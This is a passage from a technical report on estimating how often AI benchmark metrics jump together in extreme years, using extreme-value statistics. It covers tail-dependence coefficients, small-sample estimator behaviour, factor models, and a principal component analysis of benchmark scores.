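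Lescart and colleagues found this problem in real data. They took weekly maxima of daily autumn rainfall from 1950 to 2024 for Brussels and nearby Nivelles, and fitted the generalized Pareto model to the 187 weeks in which at least one place exceeded its 90% level. The fitted chi(u) was almost constant, while the observed chi(u) fell in the most extreme weeks. The model also made the tails of the individual margins too heavy. This was a favourable case for the model, since the two places are close together and their rainfall is strongly linked.

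### Ledford and Tawn's eta

Ledford and Tawn (1996) proposed a rule that allows extremes to separate. They assumed that for high u,

P(both metrics exceed their u-quantiles) = L(1 − u) × (1 − u)^(1/eta).

L varies slowly enough to be nearly constant over a limited range. If eta is 1 and L does not tend to zero, the metrics are asymptotically dependent, and lambda is the limit of L. If eta is between 0.5 and 1, the metrics are asymptotically independent, but their joint extremes become rare more slowly than they would under independence. Independent metrics have an eta of 0.5, and lower values mean that a jump in one metric makes an equally rare jump in the other less likely than usual. For a normal pair with correlation ρ, eta is (1 + ρ)/2, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an eta of 0.75.

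The forecaster multiplies the joint probability at the 10% level by 0.1^(1/eta) to estimate it at the 1% level. This factor is 0.1 under asymptotic dependence and about 0.046 with an eta of 0.75. The table shows the results of applying both factors to a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, whose joint probability at the 10% level is 3.2%.

| Rule | Factor per tenfold step | Joint probability at the 1% level | At the 0.1% level |
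|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic dependence (eta = 1) | 0.1 | 0.32% | 0.032% |
| eta = 0.75 | 0.046 | 0.15% | 0.0070% |
| eta = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.032% | 0.00032% |
| True values for the normal pair | 0.040, then 0.042 | 0.13% | 0.0054% |

The rule with an eta of 0.75 gives estimates that are close but slightly too high, because L also falls a little for a normal pair. Assuming asymptotic dependence overestimates the joint probability by a factor of 2.5 after one step and 6 after two.

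The steps are smaller if the forecaster starts from the 5% level, where this pair has a joint probability of 1.2%. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.24% at the 1% level, and multiplying by 0.2^1.333, or 0.117, gives 0.14%.

Metrics with an eta of 0.5 can still be dependent, because L can be above 1. The Frank copula has an eta of 0.5, but with a Kendall's tau of 1/3 its joint probability at the 1% level is 0.033%, more than three times the value under independence. Eta describes only how quickly the joint probability falls, so the forecaster still needs a good estimate of it at the starting level.

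To estimate eta, the forecaster can put both metrics on the exponential scale and take the smaller value in each period. If Ledford and Tawn's assumption holds, the smaller values above a high threshold exceed it by about eta on average. The estimate can depend heavily on the threshold. Using their own more flexible model for Brussels and Nivelles, Lescart and colleagues estimated an eta of 0.85 from the 522 weeks in which at least one place exceeded its 70% level, but 0.66 from the 187 weeks above the 90% level. The corresponding factors for a tenfold step are 0.067 and 0.031, so the choice of threshold changed the extrapolation by about a factor of two.

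### Heffernan and Tawn's conditional model

Eta only concerns cases where both metrics are extreme. Heffernan and Tawn (2004) asked instead what happens to the other metrics when one of them is extreme. Let X and Y be the coding and mathematics surprises, on a scale with exponential tails. When X is above a high threshold, their model is

Y = aX + X^b × Z,

where Z is random and independent of X. The parameter a, between −1 and 1, is the share of the coding surprise that carries over to mathematics. The parameter b, which is below 1, controls how the spread around this value changes as X grows.

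If a is 1 and b is 0, then Y = X + Z. The gap between the metrics doesn't depend on X, so they are asymptotically dependent, as in the generalized Pareto model. For a normal pair, a is ρ² and b is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, a is 0.25, and Z is typically about 0.42 at the levels considered here. A coding surprise at the 1% level has an X of 4.6, so Y is typically 0.25 × 4.6 + √4.6 × 0.42 = 2.05, which is at the 13% level. At the 0.1% level, X is 6.9 and Y is typically 2.83, which is at the 6% level. These results use the same a and b and are close to the exact values of 12% and 6%.

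To extrapolate, the forecaster estimates a and b from the periods in which coding was above the threshold and keeps the leftover values of Z. The forecaster then simulates coding surprises beyond the level of interest, attaches a randomly chosen Z to each, and calculates Y. The share of simulations in which mathematics also exceeds its level is an estimate of chi. With more metrics, the forecaster estimates a and b separately for each and, for each simulation, draws all the Z values from the same period to preserve the links between the metrics.

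This approach estimates from the data which of the two kinds of tail applies, and its results are useful if coding has already jumped and someone wants to know what to expect of mathematics. But a model fitted to years with large coding surprises and one fitted to years with large mathematics surprises can give different probabilities that both jump. The simulations can also only reuse the values of Z in the record, and twenty annual surprises with a threshold at the 80% level provide four.

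The model can also detect dependence that reverses in the extremes. *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (Leonelli and Gamerman, 2026) fitted it to daily maxima of fine particles and ozone from four warm seasons at a monitoring station in Beijing. The two pollutants had a rank correlation of 0.23 overall. Given extreme particle levels, however, the estimate of a for ozone was −0.35 (90% interval −1.00 to −0.09), meaning that ozone tended to be below its median on the days with the most particles.

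### Three metrics

A forecaster can't work out the probability that three metrics all jump together from the probabilities for each pair alone. Suppose each of the three has a 5% chance of jumping, and every pair jumps together with probability 2.1%, as in the shared-shock example.

If a single kind of shock causes nearly all of these joint jumps, it moves all three metrics. Adding a third metric to that example gives

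0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306³ = 0.0200,

so all three jump with probability 2.0%, almost the same as for a pair. But three kinds of advance could also produce the same pairwise figures. One might help coding and mathematics, another coding and science, and the third mathematics and science, each with probability 2.1% and never two in the same year. Each metric would then jump because of these advances in 4.2% of years and alone in another 0.8%. All three would never jump together.

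The chance that at least two metrics jump also differs, at 6.3% with the three separate advances and about 2.3% with the shared shock. Every pairwise coefficient is the same in both cases, including lambda, eta and the exact joint probability at the 5% level.

Choosing a copula for all three metrics fills this gap with an assumption. With a Gaussian copula and correlations of 0.5, each pair jumps together with probability 1.2% and all three with probability 0.50%. Eta for all three together is 2/3. Making each metric's jump ten times rarer multiplies the probability that all three jump together by about 0.032, against 0.046 for a pair, so joint jumps in all three metrics become rare faster than joint jumps in two.

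Three metrics have four such coefficients, one for each pair and one for the triple, and estimating them together can distort the estimate for a pair. When Leonelli and Gamerman added coarse particles to their analysis, the eta for fine particles and ozone rose from 0.55 to 0.85, although the data for that pair had not changed. They traced this to how their three-variable model adds up the dependence of the pairs. But the fitted values of chi at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels stayed at 0.13, 0.07 and 0.02. This is a good reason to report joint probabilities at stated levels and treat the limiting coefficients with caution.

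### Lopsided dependence

Lambda compares the two metrics only at equal levels of rarity, which lie along the diagonal of a graph with one metric on each axis. It can therefore miss dependence that is strongest away from the diagonal.

Suppose that coding scores jump only because of general advances, which raise mathematics scores by less, and that mathematics scores also jump for reasons of their own. The extreme case of the asymmetric logistic model, one of the families Ferreira lists, can represent a version of this in which all of coding's extremes are shared but only a fifth of those in mathematics are. At high levels, the probability that coding has a surprise in its top fraction p and mathematics has one in its top fraction q is then the smaller of p and 0.2q.

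At equal levels, the joint probability is 0.2p, so lambda is 0.2. But every coding surprise in the top 1% comes with a mathematics surprise in the top 5%. In a symmetric model where one fifth of each metric's extremes are shared, lambda is also 0.2, but only 20% of the top 1% coding surprises would come with a mathematics surprise in the top 5%. A forecaster who knew only lambda could not tell whether this share was 20% or 100%.

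Pickands' function shows the difference. If w is the weight on mathematics, both curves have a height of 0.9 at w = 0.5, the point used to calculate lambda. The symmetric curve is lowest there, but the lopsided one keeps falling until w = 0.83, where it touches the V-shaped curve for complete dependence. Checking unequal thresholds as well therefore makes sense, especially when one metric covers a narrow skill and the other a broad one.

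### Models that cover both kinds of tail

The methods so far require the forecaster to assume either asymptotic dependence or asymptotic independence before fitting a model. Generalized Pareto models are suitable only for asymptotic dependence, and models built for asymptotic independence are suitable only for that case. Much recent work aims at models that can represent either kind, so that the fitted parameters determine which one applies.

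One way to build such a model is to multiply a shared random factor R by a separate random part for each metric. *Neural Bayes inference for complex bivariate extremal dependence models* (André, Wadsworth and Huser, 2025) uses four models with this structure. The kind of tail dependence is determined by whether the largest values come mainly from R or from the separate parts. In one of the models, a parameter δ between 0 and 1 sets how heavy the tail of R is compared with those of the separate parts. Suppose the separate parts are independent. If δ is 0.6, R produces most of the extremes and lambda is 0.5. If δ is 0.4, the separate parts have the heavier tails, so lambda is zero and eta is 2/3. For AI metrics, R could represent general advances, and the separate parts luck or specialised work on each test.

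Another approach, geometric extremes, starts from the shape of the data. It puts n observations on the exponential scale and divides every value by ln(n). As n grows, the cloud of points fills a fixed shape called the limit set. For two independent metrics, this shape is a triangle whose long edge crosses the diagonal at (0.5, 0.5). For a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, the edge crosses at (0.75, 0.75), and for asymptotically dependent metrics the shape reaches the corner at (1, 1). In these cases the coordinate of the crossing is eta. The rest of the outline describes unequal thresholds, so the limit set also covers lopsided dependence. According to *A Geometric Framework for the Bayesian Estimation of Joint Environmental Extremes* (2026), the outline consistently connects the descriptions of Ledford and Tawn and of Heffernan and Tawn.

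To estimate the shape, statisticians describe each point by its radius, X + Y, and its angle, X / (X + Y). An angle near 0.5 means that both metrics contributed about equally, and one near 0 or 1 means that a single metric accounts for most of the total. For a given angle, only the radius is left to model, so single-variable methods apply. *Modelling non-stationary extremal dependence through a geometric approach* (2025) uses the angle as a predictor of the radius and lets the dependence change over time, which would be valuable for AI metrics if there were enough data. For more variables, *Generative Machine Learning for Multivariate Angular Simulation* (2025) uses neural networks to generate angles. Drawing a radius for each angle then gives simulated extremes beyond the observed ones. *Geometric modelling of spatial extremes* (2025) applies the geometric approach to measurements at many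 locations.

Most of these methods fix the threshold for the radius in advance. Leonelli and Gamerman instead estimate it with the other parameters, so that uncertainty about where the tail begins carries over into the results. They also compared their model with the Heffernan–Tawn model and an earlier geometric model on the Beijing data. At the 90% level, where there were observations to fit, the models gave a chi of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. At the 99% level, which the two pollutants had never both exceeded on the same day, they gave 0.020, almost zero and 0.011. Three reasonable models therefore gave similar estimates within the range of the data, but conflicting answers beyond it about whether joint extremes were more or less common than under independence.

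Many flexible models have likelihoods that are slow or impossible to calculate. André and colleagues instead draw parameters at random, simulate data sets from them, and train a neural network to recover the parameters from the data. They used 500,000 simulated data sets to train the network for parameter estimation. Once trained, it estimates the parameters for new data in milliseconds. Lescart and colleagues fitted their rainfall model in the same way.

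The sample sizes in these studies are much larger than any record of AI progress:

| Work | Main simulation tests | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| André and colleagues | Trained on 100 to 1,500 observations, tested on 1,000 | Changes in the Earth's magnetic field at three locations |
| Lescart and colleagues | Trained on 100 to 1,000 observations, tested on 1,000 | 187 to 671 weeks of high rainfall |
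| Leonelli and Gamerman | 4,000 and 8,000 observations | 732 days of air pollution |

With 1,000 observations, the network for one of André and colleagues' models recognised 94% of asymptotically dependent data sets and 98% of asymptotically independent ones. These tests used data simulated from the same model as the training data, which is easier than using real data. Even then, individual parameters can remain uncertain. When the true eta was 0.75, Lescart and colleagues' 95% intervals were 0.24 wide on average. With an interval from 0.63 to 0.87, making each metric's jump ten times rarer would multiply the chance of a joint jump by between 0.026 and 0.071.

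The kind of tail is harder to determine if the model is wrong. Leonelli and Gamerman simulated 8,000 observations from a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, which is asymptotically independent. Their model still gave asymptotic dependence a probability of 0.60, up from a prior probability of 0.25. This is partly because the shapes in their model cannot match the limit set of a normal pair. Leonelli and Gamerman conclude that a low probability of asymptotic dependence is reliable evidence against it, while a high one only means that the data can't rule it out.

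Their model did better at estimating joint probabilities. With 4,000 observations from the same normal pair, its typical error for chi(0.99) was 0.025, compared with 0.057 for simple counting. The true value was 0.13.

Even 8,000 observations can be too few to determine the kind of tail, so twenty annual surprises are not enough. For jumps rarer than 5%, a forecaster can use both rules and report both results. A joint probability of 1.2% at the 5% level would then become a range of 0.14% to 0.24% at the 1% level, not counting any error in the 1.2%.

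## What ten to thirty observations can and cannot show

A short record can show that two metrics tend to move together, but it contains only one or two of their best years, which is too few to show much about whether they still move together then.

### Counting coincidences

Suppose two metrics, A and B, are each observed over twenty periods, and each metric's top two periods are those with its largest surprises. If the metrics are independent, A's top two periods are equally likely to be any of the 190 possible pairs. Of these pairs, 153 contain neither of B's top two periods, 36 contain one and 1 contains both. The table compares these probabilities with those for a Gumbel copula with a Kendall's tau of 1/3, which has a lambda of 0.41.

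| Periods in the top two of both metrics | Independent | Gumbel, tau of 1/3 | Gumbel divided by independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 29% | 0.36 |
| One | 18.9% | 57% | 3.0 |
| Two | 0.5% | 14% | 26 |

Observing one coincidence is therefore weak evidence of dependence, and observing none is weak evidence against it. Two coincidences would be strong evidence of dependence, but six out of seven records would contain fewer than two even if the Gumbel copula were correct.

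The number of observations makes little difference between ten and thirty. If two metrics are independent and each has one best period out of ten, those periods coincide 10% of the time. If each has three best periods out of thirty, at least one coincides 28% of the time, and two or more coincide 2% of the time.

These figures assume that the forecaster chose the pair of metrics in advance. With three independent metrics and twenty periods, there is a 49% chance that at least one pair has a coincidence. Ten independent metrics form 45 pairs and produce nine coincidences on average, so a search through many benchmarks will almost always find some that seem to peak together.

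The forecaster learns even less from counting jumps above a fixed threshold. Suppose that two metrics each have a 5% chance of jumping in any year, and always jump together. A twenty-year record still has a 36% chance of containing no jumps. A record without a joint jump is therefore compatible with any annual joint probability from 0.25%, the value under independence, to 5%.

### How long the record would need to be

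The obvious estimate of chi(0.95) is the share of A's jumps that come with a jump in B. If A has jumped m times, this share has a standard error of about

√(chi × (1 − chi) / m).

With a chi of 0.4, a standard error of 0.1 requires 0.24 / m = 0.01, so m is 24 jumps. Because jumps happen in 5% of periods, the forecaster would need 24 / 0.05 = 480 periods, or 40 years of monthly data. Even then, an interval of two standard errors either side would run from 0.2 to 0.6, giving a joint probability between 1% and 3%.

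This calculation assumes the jump thresholds are known. Garcin and Nicolas (2023), in *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient*, derived a variance formula for thresholds that come from the ranks of the data. For a Gumbel copula with a chi(0.95) of 0.4, their formula gives a standard error of 0.088 with 480 periods. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 370 periods, which is still 31 years of monthly data. Monthly data also measure only how often jumps with a 5% chance per month happen together. Reaching the same precision for annual jumps would take hundreds of years of data.

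With twenty periods, only the best one lies in the top 5%. The estimate of chi(0.95) is therefore 1 if both metrics have the same best period and 0 otherwise. Under the Gumbel copula in the table, 37% of records would give an estimate of 1 and the rest would give 0.

### What the whole record can show

Kendall's tau uses every period, so a forecaster can estimate it much better than chi. The next table assumes the true copula is the same Gumbel copula, with a joint probability of 2.2% at the 5% level. It gives the approximate range containing 95% of the estimates of tau, and the joint probabilities that a forecaster who correctly chose the Gumbel family would calculate from those estimates.

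| Periods | Standard error of tau | Range of estimated tau | Range of estimated joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | below 0 to 0.79 | 0.25% to 4.2% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.63 | 0.5% to 3.6% |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.57 | 0.9% to 3.3% |

With ten periods of data, the joint probability could lie almost anywhere between its values under independence and perfect dependence. Thirty periods narrow that range to a factor of about four, but only if the forecaster already knows the copula family. With Kendall's tau fixed at 1/3, changing the family alone moved the joint probability from 0.48% to 2.56%.

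### How the standard estimators performed

In one of the most detailed simulation studies of tail-dependence estimators, Frahm and colleagues used four distributions, all with a Kendall's tau of 1/3. One was a generalized hyperbolic distribution, with a lambda of zero and elliptical contours like the normal distribution's. The other three had a lambda of 0.44: a Student t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, a modified Frank copula with dependence only in the upper tail, and a Gumbel copula that treats the two variables unequally. For each distribution, they generated 1,000 samples at each of three sizes (250, 1,000 and 5,000 points).

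They compared six methods:

- *Fitted copula*: fit a t copula to the hyperbolic and t data or a Gumbel copula to the modified Frank data, and calculate lambda from the parameters.
- *Elliptical*: assume elliptical contours and estimate how heavy the tails are from the extreme points.
- *Archimedean tail*: fit a Clayton copula to the points in the joint tail, turned round so that its dependent corner faces the joint highs.
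- *CFG*: average a function of all the ranks, assuming an extreme value copula. The name comes from Capéraà, Fougères and Genest.
- *SEC*: calculate chi(u) directly from the share of points above a high threshold.
- *LOG*: use the same count in a logarithmic formula.

The table gives the average estimate of lambda. Blank cells mark combinations that Frahm and colleagues left out because the data clearly didn't suit the method.

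| Method | Hyperbolic (true value 0), 250 points | Hyperbolic, 5,000 points | Student t (0.44), 250 points | Modified Frank (0.44), 250 points | Unequal Gumbel (0.44), 250 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted copula | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.39 | |
| Elliptical | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.44 | | |
| Archimedean tail | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.44 | |
| CFG | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| SEC | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
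| LOG | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

When lambda was 0.44 and the assumptions were right, the estimates were close to the true value even with 250 observations. When lambda was zero, the average estimate from every method was clearly positive. The CFG method gave 0.36 for the hyperbolic data and 0.39 for the modified Frank data, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either estimate. Someone with 250 observations and an estimate of 0.38 could not tell which of the two distributions had produced the data.

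More data did not always make the estimates more accurate. For the hyperbolic data, the average CFG estimate was 0.36 at both 250 and 5,000 points, while the standard deviation of the estimates fell from 0.044 to 0.010. About the same error therefore equaled 8 standard deviations at 250 points and 34 at 5,000.

These errors matter less for jumps with a 5% chance than for rarer ones. For a jointly normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, lambda is zero and chi(0.95) is 0.24, so an estimate of 0.2 would be far from lambda but close to chi(0.95).

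Frahm and colleagues thought a parametric method might be preferable for samples as small as 250, despite the risk of choosing the wrong model, because the nonparametric methods were too unstable. The case for a simple parametric model is even stronger with twenty observations.

### When a scatter plot misleads

Frahm and colleagues also warned against judging tail dependence by eye. They drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two bivariate normal distributions, one with 70% weight, means of 0 and a correlation of 0.5, and the other with 30% weight, means of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. This mixture has a lambda of zero, but the plot looked much like a plot of 2,000 points from a Gumbel copula with a lambda of 0.64. The LOG estimates for the two samples were also nearly the same at every threshold.

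This mixture could describe AI progress if most years were ordinary and everything advanced faster in some good years. If so, a forecaster could safely use the Gumbel copula within the range of the data, but it would overestimate the chance of much rarer joint jumps.

In their other example, poorly fitting margins hide real dependence. They drew 3,000 points from a Gumbel copula with θ = 2, which has a lambda of 0.59, and gave both variables the heavy tails of a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. When they converted the values to probability levels using fitted normal margins, almost all visible sign of upper tail dependence disappeared. The dependence was plain when they used ranks instead.

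A wrong margin also changes how many jumps the forecaster records. This t distribution has a standard deviation of 1.73, so a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations lies at 2.85. Values exceed it 3.3% of the time instead of 5%. The joint probability falls from 3.0% to 1.9%, although the copula is the same.

### Choosing a threshold

Estimators that use only the extremes need a threshold above which observations count as extreme. A high threshold leaves few observations, so the estimate varies widely from one sample to the next. A lower threshold adds observations, but these are less extreme and can bias the estimate. Ferreira shows both effects in 84 monthly maxima of share price falls, where the estimates were erratic with only a few extreme points and became biased as more were added.

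The table shows the trade-off for a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5. A forecaster who wants chi(0.95), which is 0.24, might estimate chi at a lower threshold instead. The typical error combines the resulting bias with the standard error from the simple formula above.

| Periods counted as extreme | True chi at that threshold | Bias | Typical error, 20 periods | Typical error, 500 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
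| Top 5% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Top 10% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Top 20% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Top 30% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

With 500 periods, the top 5% is the best choice. With twenty periods, the top 20% is slightly better than the other choices, but its typical error is larger than the quantity being estimated.

Frahm and colleagues chose thresholds with a plateau-finding algorithm. It calculates the estimate at every threshold, smooths the results, and looks for a run of neighbouring thresholds where the estimate is stable. The length of the run is about the square root of the number of observations. With twenty periods the run is four thresholds long, which is short enough to look stable by chance. The final estimate could then be an average of the estimates from the best one, two, three and four periods.

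Garcin and Nicolas instead chose the threshold that minimises the variance plus the squared bias. The bias depends on the true copula, which is unknown, so they approximated that copula with a Gumbel or Clayton copula fitted to the tail. Both have tail dependence in the relevant corner. In their simulations, this method worked about as well as the plateau algorithm. But for 500 points from a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, where lambda is zero, its average estimate was 0.30, and the plateau algorithm's was 0.28. Using the top 1% gave 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

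### Why bootstrap intervals mislead

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval for an estimate. The analyst draws periods at random from the record, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the original, then recomputes the estimate. The spread of the estimates over thousands of such records gives the interval.

Resampling fails for events so rare that the record may not contain them. If no joint jump happened in twenty years, no resampled record can contain one, and the interval for the joint probability runs from 0 to 0. If one happened, the resampled records mostly contain zero to three copies of it, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 15%. The joint probability cannot exceed 5%, so this interval rules out no possible value.

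Estimators that use all the ranks give narrower intervals, but these can be centered far from the true value. The bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies, so it cannot detect a bias that is present in every resample. For the hyperbolic data with 250 points, an interval of two standard deviations around the average CFG estimate would run from 0.27 to 0.44, although the true value is zero. On the same data, four of the six methods had average errors of more than two standard deviations.

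The estimated variance can be wrong too. *Causal and conditional tail coefficients* (2026) studied a related coefficient in a case where its variance should vanish in large samples. In finite samples, both the bootstrap and a direct formula overstated the variance. The coefficient's estimate barely varied but was too low.

It is better to simulate twenty-period records from several copulas and count how often each produces a record similar to the real one, as the coincidence table does for two copulas. This gives a list of models that remain plausible, which reflects the uncertainty more accurately than an interval based on only one of them.

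### What a test can detect

Frahm and colleagues recommend testing for tail dependence before estimating it, as do Garcin and Nicolas. This is sensible advice for large samples, but with twenty observations the tests have little power.

Testing for ordinary independence is easier than estimating lambda. A forecaster with twenty periods who uses Kendall's tau and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would detect dependence in a Gumbel copula with a tau of 1/3 about two thirds of the time. The coincidence count would detect it only 14% of the time, because it takes two coincidences to reject independence. But the forecaster learns nothing about lambda by rejecting independence, because a normal pair with the same tau would lead to rejection about as often.

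The forecaster could estimate Ledford and Tawn's eta to find out which kind of tail the metrics have. Eta is 1 under asymptotic dependence and 0.75 for a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (Ghosh, 2014) describes the standard estimate, which uses the smaller of the two surprises in each period. The estimate's standard error is about eta divided by the square root of the number of these smaller values above the threshold.

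Twenty periods might provide four values above the threshold. With four values, a test of eta = 1 with a 5% false alarm rate would reject eta = 1 for the normal pair only 11% of the time. Rejecting it 80% of the time would take about 80 values above the threshold, or 800 periods if the threshold keeps the top tenth. These figures assume the favourable case, in which the slowly varying part of Ledford and Tawn's formula is constant.

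Ghosh's own estimators give less weight to outliers, so a few bad data points cannot distort eta. This could help if a change of harness produced a false jump. But in a record of twenty periods, the outlier may be the only real joint jump, and the estimators would then give less weight to the most relevant observation.

Even with share prices, a test's result can depend on the threshold. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) tested three pairs of American companies for asymptotic independence. The tests rejected it for JP Morgan and Citibank but not for JP Morgan and IBM. For Citibank and IBM, the result changed with the number of extreme observations used.

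Assuming a specific model gives a test more power. *Modeling spatial processes with unknown extremal dependence class* (2017) uses a model in which a single parameter determines the kind of tail dependence. A test of this parameter was more powerful with five variables than with two, but using ten added little more. A forecaster could therefore learn more about the tail from several AI metrics than from one pair, provided that a single parameter describes them all. The test relies on a normal approximation that holds only for large samples.

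Other recent tests address different questions but need just as much data. *Classification of Extremal Dependence in Financial Markets via Bootstrap Inference* (2025) sorts pairs into four classes, from asymptotic independence to full dependence, according to the directions in which their extremes lie. *A Kullback-Leibler divergence test for multivariate extremes* (2026) checks whether two samples have the same extremal dependence, which could show whether AI metrics became more closely linked after 2024. The paper demonstrates the test's power with 2,000 observations in each sample.

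### Do newer estimators help?

Some estimators work well with as few as 50 observations if their assumptions hold. *Nonparametric estimation of the tail-dependence coefficient* (Ferreira, 2013) tested three estimators on 50 points from a Gumbel copula with a lambda of 0.68. The typical error was 0.10 for the estimator that averages the higher of each observation's two rank levels, 0.06 for a corrected version of CFG, and 0.20 for a simple count of extremes. The first two had smaller errors because they use every observation.

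Some estimators of lambda, the tail dependence coefficient, can produce an estimate from so few observations only by assuming an extreme value copula. One of them, the rank-average estimator, gave almost the same average estimate for data with no tail dependence as for data with a great deal of it. For 50 points from a hyperbolic distribution like the one Frahm and colleagues used, where lambda is zero, the estimates averaged 0.43. For a t distribution with a lambda of 0.44, the average was within 0.01 of the true value.

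Ferreira tried to correct this by splitting the data into blocks and keeping only the maximum of each, since maxima should be closer to an extreme value copula. For 500 points from a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, this reduced the rank-average estimator's bias from 0.40 to 0.23 with blocks of 15, and to 0.21 with blocks of 30. Longer blocks increased the bias again, because 500 points provide only five blocks of 90. A record of twenty periods is far too short for this method.

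A forecaster could instead test the assumption. Kojadinovic, Segers and Yan (2011), in *Large-sample tests of extreme-value dependence for multivariate copulas*, developed tests for two to five variables, but the p-values are large-sample approximations.

*Asymptotic Theory of Tail Dependence and Bootstrap for Checkerboard Copulas* (2026) smooths the empirical copula by spreading its probability over a grid. For a Gumbel copula with a lambda of 0.586, this gave less bias and a much lower mean squared error than the usual count, with the largest gains in the smaller samples. The method could help a forecaster who already has good reason to expect tail dependence. But the Gumbel copula has tail dependence by construction, so the result does not show whether the method would wrongly find it in data that has none.

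*Measuring Extreme Tail Association* (2026) proposes a rank-based coefficient that can differ depending on which variable comes first, which would suit lopsided links between a broad metric and a narrow one. The coefficient needs a threshold, and the paper suggests choosing one by looking for a range where the estimate is stable. *Directional Dependence of Extreme Events* (2026) also measures lopsided dependence and reports accurate results, but from samples of 1,000 and 5,000 observations.

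Estimates can also improve slowly as records get longer. *Extremal correlation coefficient for functional data* (2024) estimated the link between extremes of whole curves, such as a share's price over a day. Increasing the sample from 100 pairs of curves to 2,000 raised the number of extremes used from about eight to about 63, but reduced the largest standard error only from 0.19 to 0.15.

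## Adding information through shared causes, pooling and prior judgement

Twenty observations are compatible with almost any joint probability between the values implied by independence and perfect dependence, so most of the estimate has to come from other evidence. The most useful evidence is usually about shared causes. If two metrics jump in the same year, something probably moved both, and a forecaster can ask what could do that and how often it happens.

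### A common factor

The factor copula described earlier writes each metric's surprise as

X_i = a_i × M + √(1 − a_i²) × e_i,

where M is the common factor, e_i the metric's own noise and a_i its loading. Whether two such metrics have tail dependence turns on how heavy the tail of M is. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, derived a general formula for the tail dependence between a factor and a variable that it influences. If M is normal, lambda is zero whatever distribution the noise has. If M and the noise both follow a Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and the same scale, the coefficient is

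λ_i = a_i^ν / (a_i^ν + (1 − a_i²)^(ν/2)).

With heavy tails, a huge surprise almost always comes from one huge term rather than two fairly large ones, so λ_i is the share of the metric's most extreme surprises that come from the factor. At a loading of 0.71, the factor and the noise contribute equally, and the share is one half for any ν.

Malevergne and Sornette point out in *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements* that when two metrics share a factor, lambda for the pair is the smaller of their two coefficients with that factor. A factor move large enough to push the less sensitive metric over its threshold will push the other over too. With 3 degrees of freedom, loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 give coefficients of 0.90 and 0.16, so lambda for the pair is 0.16. In the paper's data on American shares from 1991 to 2000, Hewlett-Packard had an upper coefficient of 0.12 with the market index and Texaco had 0.03.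 If the market were the only thing the two companies shared, the coefficient between them would be 0.03.

The factor M and the noise can also have different tails. If M's tail is heavier, every sufficiently extreme surprise comes from M and lambda is 1. If the noise's tail is heavier, lambda is 0, as in the earlier example of correlated metrics with separate jumps.

Malevergne and Sornette recommend this approach because it replaces a count of joint extremes with quantities that are easier to estimate, such as a correlation and the heaviness of a tail. It works with ten years of daily share prices, but twenty annual surprises are too few to estimate how heavy the factor's tail is, and lambda is very sensitive to it. For two metrics with loadings of 0.8, lambda is 0.70 with 3 degrees of freedom and 0.95 with 10. But a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom is already close to normal, and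 a normal factor gives a lambda of zero. Malevergne and Sornette call this behaviour surprising. It arises because lambda describes surprises so extreme that even a slightly heavy tail dominates.

The joint probability at a stated threshold is better behaved. The next table compares two factor models in which both metrics have a loading of 0.71, so their correlation is 0.5 in each.

| Chance that each metric jumps | Joint jump, normal factor and noise | Joint jump, t factor and noise (ν = 3) |
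|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.34% |
| 0.1% | 0.0054% | about 0.04% |

The choice of tail for the shared factor, like the choice between the Gaussian and t copulas, makes only a modest difference at the 5% level, so a forecaster asking about 5% jumps does not need to know much about that tail.

### A shared shock

The alternative is to leave the ordinary years alone and model the shared shock directly, as in the earlier example with a 2% shock. If a shock arrives with probability s each year and makes both metrics jump, and each metric jumps with total probability p, the joint probability is

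s + (p − s)² / (1 − s).

With p fixed at 5%, s is the only unknown, and the joint probability is just slightly larger than s. People can probably debate s more easily than degrees of freedom, because they can ask what counts as a shock, how many there have been, and whether the next one would reach both metrics.

The record adds little to that argument. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking every value of s from 0% to 5% is equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5%. (It can't be higher than 5%, because each metric would then jump more than 5% of the time.) Ten years without a shock lower the average to 2.3%, and thirty years lower it to 1.9%. A single shock in ten years would raise it to about 3.2%.

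The shock model applies at one threshold and doesn't specify how large the shared jumps are, so moving from 5% jumps to 1% jumps requires a new value of s. If shared shocks cause the same proportion of jumps at both levels, s falls from 2% to 0.4% and the joint probability is about 0.40%. If the largest jumps come mostly from work on a single task, the joint probability could be far lower.

### What AI benchmark scores show about a common factor

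There is good evidence that AI models' scores share a common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The analysis uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from those of similar models.

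The first component accounts for about half the variance. All the listed weights are positive, from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. So a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others.

The second component is much weaker, barely larger than the one Epoch AI found in random data of the same shape. It gives positive weights to tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights to visual tests and hard mathematics. Five of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the title.

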